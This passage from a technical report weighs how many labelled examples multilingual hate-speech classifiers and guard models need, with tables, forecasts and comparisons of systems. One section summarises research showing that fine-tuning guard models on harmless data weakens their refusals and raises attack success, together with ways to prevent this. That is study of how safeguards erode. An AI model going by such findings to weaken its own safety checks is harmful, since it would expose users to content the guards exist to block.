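| Forgetting | The score on English posts falls too |
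| Artificial test cases | The score holds up on real posts collected in another way |

HateCheck labels its cases by type and its template cases by target group, so comparing groups and types needs no new annotation. The effect of class shares is also easy to test in Spanish, where the score held up. If the Spanish HateCheck score collapses when only 12% of the training tweets are hateful, then class shares could explain most of the fall in Hindi without any difference in topic or definition.

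### What happens to the forecast

A learning curve fitted to the local score recommends more of the data that lowers the HateCheck score. For the Arabic classifier in the table, Röttger and colleagues fitted the curve

F(N) = 0.4320 + 0.0391·ln N.

On the local test set, each doubling of the labels adds about 0.027 to the classifier's score, and reaching a target of 0.75 takes about 3,400 labels. A logarithmic curve fitted to the same classifier's HateCheck scores falls by about 0.044 with each doubling and would be near 0.30 at 3,400 labels. A team with only the local test set would see steady progress towards its target and order another 1,400 labels.

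The formal statement of the forecasting problem therefore needs a second condition. If V₁ is the score on local held-out posts and V₂ the score on an independent test, the team needs the smallest n for which

V₁(n) ≥ v and V₂(n) ≥ V₂(0) − δ,

where V₂(0) is the score with no local labels and δ is the largest fall the team will accept. Suppose δ is 0.05, and the score with 10 labels stands in for V₂(0). The Spanish classifier meets the second condition at every size. The Arabic one fails it from 20 labels onwards, when its local score is still only 0.52. In that case no number of labels from this source is enough, and the team has to change how it collects or uses them.

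### A check with two test sets

The check costs little training time, but it has to start before the first local label goes into training:

1. Build a held-out test set from the same source as the planned training data, and a second test set from a different source.
2. Score the existing classifier on both before adding any local training labels.
3. After each batch, retrain and record recall, the false-positive rate and ROC-AUC on each test set.
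4. If the local score rises and the other falls, stop ordering labels from that source until the cause is clear.

A team can write the second test set instead of drawing it from random traffic, which avoids much of the work of searching for rare harms. For HateCheck, one expert per language wrote the cases, starting from the English version, and three annotators checked each one. The experts wrote only about 400 cases per language without a template. The 246 harmful examples calculated earlier would easily be enough to detect a collapse like the one in Arabic. But cases built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so a team needs varied cases as well as enough of them.

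For some languages, suitable material already exists. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) has 34 types of test for Hindi. Six of them cover multilingual posts, on which all the models it tested did very badly. For Arabic, *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) describes 10,000 tweets that its developers selected with existing tools from a random sample of 600,000. The set therefore does not represent ordinary traffic, but its collection did not start from a list of topics.

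### Fine-tuning guard models

The same check matters for guard models, because training on a local dataset could damage abilities they already have. TWGuard's developers tested it on examples from the same pool as its training data, so its gains are not evidence that it still recognizes other kinds of harm.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless English instructions. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the answers for words of refusal. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%.

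Those figures are weak evidence about classification. Guard models normally classify prompts instead of refusing them, which is probably why Llama Guard 3 hardly refused anything to begin with. Several internal measurements for the fine-tuned Granite Guardian were exactly zero, so the training run may have failed. A larger test on WildGuard is more convincing. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four sets of harmful prompts.

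A moderation team would train on labelled examples that include harm, so it should expect less damage than this. But the experiment shows why a team should not assume that adding thousands of harmless local examples can only reduce false flags.

### Ways to limit the damage

**Mixing in earlier data** keeps the English examples in training while the classifier learns from the local ones. *XITE* (2026) found that blending English and target-language text gave better English scores than a baseline method on sentiment and other language tasks, which it attributes to continued exposure to English. Mixing requires no new labels, and it also changes the class shares. Adding 2,000 DYN21 posts to 2,000 Hindi tweets would raise the hateful share from 12% to about 33%, close to that of the Portuguese data. If the HateCheck score then recovered, the team would not know whether the English examples or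 the higher hateful share had fixed it, though it might not need to know.

Developers have also tried to protect earlier abilities by changing the training process. Hossain and colleagues added a penalty for shifts in how the model represents 80 safety prompts, half of them harmful. This restored Granite Guardian's refusals to 75% and cut successful attacks on WildGuard to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. For chat models, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares gradient surgery, which removes the part of a training update that works against a safety goal, with mixing safety examples into the training data.

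**Reweighting** gives some examples more influence in training. A team that pools languages can multiply the training error on each target-language example by a weight w. For 400 Igbo tweets to have the same total influence as 53,500 tweets in other languages, w would have to be about 134. One mislabelled Igbo tweet would then affect training as much as 134 mislabelled tweets in other languages, so a smaller weight may work better. Vangala and colleagues suggest that reweighting might extend the range over which pooling helps, but they did not test this. Bigoulaeva and colleagues handled unequal class sizes by repeating hateful posts or removing harmless ones, and found that the best method depended on the size of the dataset.

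**Separate adapters** leave the original model's weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights for each language. The strongest evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026), fully fine-tuning a model on Kinyarwanda raised its error rate on English words from 11% to 105.5% (the rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors). With LoRA, a common type of adapter, the English error rate was 12.9%. In translation, *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) trained adapters with reinforcement learning, then tested them on languages they had not been trained for, and found no meaningful loss in any of the 39 tests.

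A classifier trained with an adapter may still get worse, as Hossain and colleagues' guard models did with LoRA. But an adapter is easy to switch off, so a team can run the original classifier alongside the adapted one. If the system flags a post whenever either classifier does, it will catch every harmful post that the original would have caught, but it will also flag more harmless ones. If each classifier flags 2% of harmless posts, the two together could flag up to 4%. With 80% recall and a prevalence of 0.29%, that increase would cut precision from about 10% to between 5% and 6%.

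## Labels used by systems that were built

A team planning a classifier can also look at how many labels earlier projects used. This report has already mentioned *TWGuard*, *NaijaHate* and CREST. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model for chatbot prompts. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government uses on text in the local mix of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

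| System | Languages | Base model | Human labels | Translated or machine-made data | Test examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | 100 | XLM-R | About 30,000, all English | About 360,000 translations into 12 languages | About 2,000, plus five public sets, all machine-translated | On the 2,000, F1 of 0.85 in English and 0.78 in Hausa |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (small version) | 46 | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | None collected | 1.23 million training examples, about 63% of them translated | Public sets, one with about 29,000 examples in 17 languages | F1 of 0.87 in English, 0.66 in Indic languages |
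| LionGuard 2 | Singlish, Chinese, Malay, Tamil | OpenAI text embeddings | Six people helped choose the labelling models | 26,207 machine-labelled texts, 2,098 of them machine-written | 13,307, plus public sets and 391 cases from native speakers | F1 of 0.88 in Singlish, 0.67 in Tamil |
| TWGuard | Taiwanese Chinese | Llama Guard 3 | About 5,600 for training and testing | About 15,000 safe examples screened by software | 665 | F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.97 |
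| NaijaHate | Nigerian tweets, mostly English | A model like XLM-T, pretrained on Nigerian tweets | 4,012 for training | None | 30,000 random tweets | Average precision of 33% |

The scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The table also doesn't show how many labels any system needed, because CREST, HaloGuard and LionGuard 2 each report results for only one size of their final training set. The first LionGuard had more than three times as many training texts as LionGuard 2, yet it scored 0.58 on the Singlish test where LionGuard 2 scored 0.88. The harm categories and much else changed between versions, so the extra texts probably did not lower the score. Still, a team that took the first version's training set size as the requirement would have budgeted for about 60,000 more texts than LionGuard 2 used.

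Neither CREST nor HaloGuard collected human labels in a low-resource language. Both rely on translation to carry labels from English into the target language.

### English labels for 100 languages

CREST's developers translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R. They averaged the model's internal representations for each language and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They picked 13 languages they considered high-resource, including Tamil and Swahili, from these groups. They then translated the 30,000 English training examples into the other 12 languages and trained CREST on all 13 versions together.

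They also tested whether a language needs its own training data. On Assamese tests, a classifier trained on Assamese translations had an average F1 of 84.7 out of 100, and one trained on Hindi translations had 83.9. On Sindhi tests, the Hindi-trained classifier was slightly ahead, by 86.1 to 85.6. The training and test texts were all translated from English, so they would contain few of the insults that only Assamese or Sindhi speakers use. The comparison therefore shows that a classifier trained on Hindi translations can detect harms translated from English into Assamese, but it doesn't measure how much labelled Assamese posts would improve the results.

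CREST's average scores probably also overstate how well it works in low-resource languages. Across six test sets, the larger version averaged 86.3 in English and 83.9 in Hausa. Three of those sets contain only harmful requests, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On one of the three, the score was higher in Hausa (87.6) than in English (82.8). On Aegis, which also contains safe examples, the score fell from 85.2 in English to 78.3 in Hausa. A tendency to flag too much Hausa text would explain both results.

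Results on text that wasn't translated are mixed. The larger version scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set of Indian examples labelled according to local norms, but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a similar set covering several cultures. The smaller version scored 69.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope. The developers see the weak result as a sign of the gap between translated and natural text.

### Who checked the translations

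CREST's developers compared some of their translations with Google Translate's, but do not report having speakers of the languages check any. The comparison would catch gross errors but miss an insult that both systems translated as something harmless.

HaloGuard's developers had language models write harmful English prompts and a matching harmless prompt for each, then translate both. An early version translated only the harmful prompts, and the resulting classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence.

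Software did most of the checking. One filter removed outputs in which the model had refused to translate, and another removed text that repeated itself. A second language model checked whether each translation of a harmful text had kept the original's intent. In a trial with Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched the intent check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yorùbá, leaving filters that cannot detect a fluent mistranslation. Their results by language group leave out all seven African languages in the training data, so they don't show whether the missing check made a difference.

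Elsewhere the main problem was false alarms. The small version flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger version, with 4 billion parameters, flagged 60.7% and 52.6%. The developers compare these rates with an English rate of 4.3% from other tests. The English rate in the same set of results is 22.1%, so Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 22.5%, did about as well as English. The Indic result is bad by either comparison, because a guard model that blocks two out of three safe prompts is unusable in Hindi, however many harmful prompts it catches.

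Tan and colleagues also tried translation but gave it up. They used GPT-4o mini to translate Singaporean comments into Malay and Tamil, then trained the same classifier on different mixtures of data.

| Training data | F1 on a Tamil test |
|---|---|
| Singlish only | 0.51 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 0.23 |
| Translated Tamil only | 0.21 |
| Final system: Singlish with some English | 0.67 |

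Adding Tamil text more than halved the Tamil score. After reading some of the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that the model had softened or mistranslated toxic comments. A softened comment keeps its "harmful" label, so the classifier learns to flag harmless Tamil. The Tamil test cases are also machine translations, so machine translation alone can't fully explain the drop, which probably came from the poor quality of the added translations.

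Other projects suggest that checking the data is worthwhile. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, including one in which 40,000 filtered Hindi translations worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Those translations were used to train a chatbot to prefer some answers over others, which is a different task from moderation. CultureGuard is closer to the present problem. Its developers used language models to write 386,000 examples in nine languages and had native speakers validate the data. CultureGuard did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English.

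A basic check of translations takes little work compared with labelling a training set. A bilingual speaker who reads 50 translations a day can check 200 randomly chosen ones in four working days. If 20% of those have lost their meaning, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.

### How far stronger models cut the requirement

According to Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021), collecting and labelling the "thousands, if not millions" of examples needed for each new kind of harmful content typically took several months. In response, Meta built Few-Shot Learner, which could work from a written policy alone, from a policy and fewer than 50 examples, or from a small set of examples used for fine-tuning. Meta said the system worked in more than 100 languages but gave no scores for any of them.

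Four years later, Meta researchers published much more detailed results in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three of the company's moderation tasks. The model reads the policy and the content, reasons in writing and gives a verdict. It answered each labelled example many times, and training reinforced the answers that reached the right verdict. Later versions also rewarded sound reasoning. With 661 examples on one task and 200 on another, this method often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples.

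This is probably because the policy in the prompt already contains rules that an ordinary classifier has to learn from examples, and because a single label can be used to grade dozens of attempts.

The most extreme result comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran a similar model six times on each of 677 examples and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the whole set. Finding disagreements takes no labels, so a team could use this method for active learning. This result should be treated with some caution because the paper's counts of easy, hard and disputed examples add up to 703 instead of 677. Also, the same model's best F1 on the same task is 0.61 in another experiment, so the test or the settings must have changed.

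Recall depended heavily on the training settings. On the first task, raising the number of samples the model processed before each update from 128 to 2,048 increased recall from 0.18 to 0.85 at 90% precision. A team with modest hardware could use the same method and labels, get a recall of 0.18, and conclude that it needed thousands more labels. Choosing good settings also requires validation labels, which the headline counts don't include.

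Liu and colleagues also report that collecting expert labels at Meta is slow. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and raises the cost at least tenfold. A method that works with the policy staff's own labels therefore saves more than labeling time, because the team may never have to recruit and train reviewers for the training set. The paper doesn't specify which languages the tasks covered, so it doesn't provide evidence about low-resource languages.

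Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) report something closer to a learning curve in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to explain its reasoning before judging whether a prompt or answer was harmful.

| Training examples | Passes through the data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.828 |
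| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |
| Full training set | 5 | 0.841 |

The paper's headline result is that 500 examples brought the model within 3% of its full-data score, but the model was only 8% below that score before any training. The 500 examples delivered about four fifths of the available improvement, and only after 50 passes. With the usual five passes, the model did worse than with no training. A team that ran its pilot with five passes would have seen a curve that fell at first and blamed the labels for a fault in the training schedule.

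DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that had been given the correct answers, also wrote an explanation for each of those 500 labels, averaging about 300 word pieces. The explanations carry far more information than the labels. Using this method in Somali would require a teacher model that can explain why a Somali post is harmful. Sreedhar and colleagues used only English data and limit their conclusions to English.

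*LionGuard 2* has the best evidence here on how the base model affects results in local languages. Tan and colleagues trained the same small classifier on the same texts with six embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. F1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 for Singlish and from 0.04 to 0.67 for Tamil. No realistic number of extra labels is likely to make up for a model that barely represents Tamil. Model size mattered less in an earlier trial with about 31,000 Singlish sentences. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 raised the score on one test from 0.86 to 0.90 and gained nothing on another, while training took 16 hours on a high-end graphics processor instead of a minute on an ordinary one. It is therefore worth testing several base models on a small set of target-language labels before ordering a large training set.

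### Machine labels in place of human ones

Tan and colleagues used three language models, rather than people, to label their training data. To choose the models, they had six people and six language models label the same texts, then used a statistical test to find which models agreed with the group well enough to stand in for a human annotator. The three that passed each labelled all the training data, and the developers discarded any text on which the models disagreed.

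This was probably a good way to get clean training data, but it removes hard cases. The same models appear to have labelled the 13,307 test texts, so the score on that set partly measures agreement with other language models. On the 391 cases from native speakers, which are a more independent check, LionGuard 2 beat its nearest competitor by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay, but did only moderately well in Tamil.

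Machine labelling did much worse in Bangla. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. F1 scores were often below 0.45. Hasan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people with different identities. When they changed "journalist" to "not journalist", GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its label on 31% of comments. Many models wrote explanations close to the human ones but chose the wrong label, so a supervisor who checked only the explanations would have missed the errors.

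None of the 17 models met the study's standard for a human-like annotator, which was an F1 of 0.85. The task was hard, with six overlapping labels such as "offensive" and "harmful". When the researchers gave some of the smaller models fewer labels to choose from, their scores rose. A team that needs only "safe" or "unsafe" should expect better results.

The models, which include GPT-3.5, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also several generations older than current frontier models. In the AfriHate results, even GPT-4o beat fine-tuned classifiers in some languages. The Bangla results are therefore a poor guide to what a model released in late 2026 can do, though they are still a good reason to test a model before trusting its labels.

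Translating each post into English and classifying the translation is another way to avoid training labels. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which this method beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. They also cite evidence that some harmful language changes meaning in translation, as the Basque insult *uso* would if it were translated as "dove".

### A budget made of test labels

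If a current model works well enough when given only a written policy, the team needs no training labels, and needs human labels mainly to show that the model works. By the formula used earlier, measuring a recall of about 0.80 to within five points takes 246 harmful examples, and measuring a false-positive rate of about 2% to within one point takes roughly 750 harmless ones. If three people label each of these roughly 1,000 examples, they make about 3,000 judgements, which is 60 person-days of work at 50 judgements a day.

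The team also needs a small separate set for choosing the prompt's wording. Hasan and colleagues found that labels changed when they rewrote the instructions, so a team that tried ten prompts on the test set and kept the best would overestimate that prompt's performance. For a rare category, the team still has to find the 246 harmful examples, which can take more work than everything else combined.

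Borrowed test sets can help if their labels match the team's policy. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their model's apparent errors in English and decided that 51.5% were mistakes in the test labels. They judged by their own policy, so another company might side with the original annotators on disputed prompts, such as one that asked for a joke about men.

Test labels remain useful when the model changes. Tan and colleagues point out that an update to OpenAI's embeddings may force them to retrain and test again. A team that prompts a commercial model faces the same problem, but it can rerun its existing test set without paying for new labels until the language or the policy changes.

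### Posts that never reach an annotator

Every forecast assumes that the team has posts to label. For *Think Outside the Data*, researchers interviewed 22 experts who work on harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, and found that this assumption often fails because technology companies control the posts and outside researchers struggle to get them. A plan to label 1,000 posts is of little use to a team that cannot collect 1,000 suitable ones, let alone the hundreds of thousands it may have to screen to find examples of a rare harm.

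Access affects the classifier's inputs as well as its training data. The example prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. A university team with the same number of labels but only the text of each post would be solving a harder problem.

The interviews also point to poor language detection. Teams usually collect posts with software that guesses each post's language, and it does badly on text that mixes languages. If it discards Maghrebi Arabic posts that contain a lot of French, those posts will be missing from both the training set and the test set. The learning curve may then look regular and the forecast may prove accurate, even though the classifier fails on a common way of writing. More labels from the same collection won't fix this. Before labelling starts, a native speaker could read a few hundred rejected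 posts to see what the software discards.

The experts also described models and cleaning tools that were designed around English and handle languages with complex word forms badly. A Quechua word can carry several suffixes, so the same insult may appear in many forms, and a classifier may need more examples to cover them than a curve measured in English would suggest.

Tan and colleagues' classifier for Singapore performed much better when trained on local text. Its average F1 was 45.3 with public English datasets alone, 80.3 with comments from Singaporean forums, and 81.5 with both.
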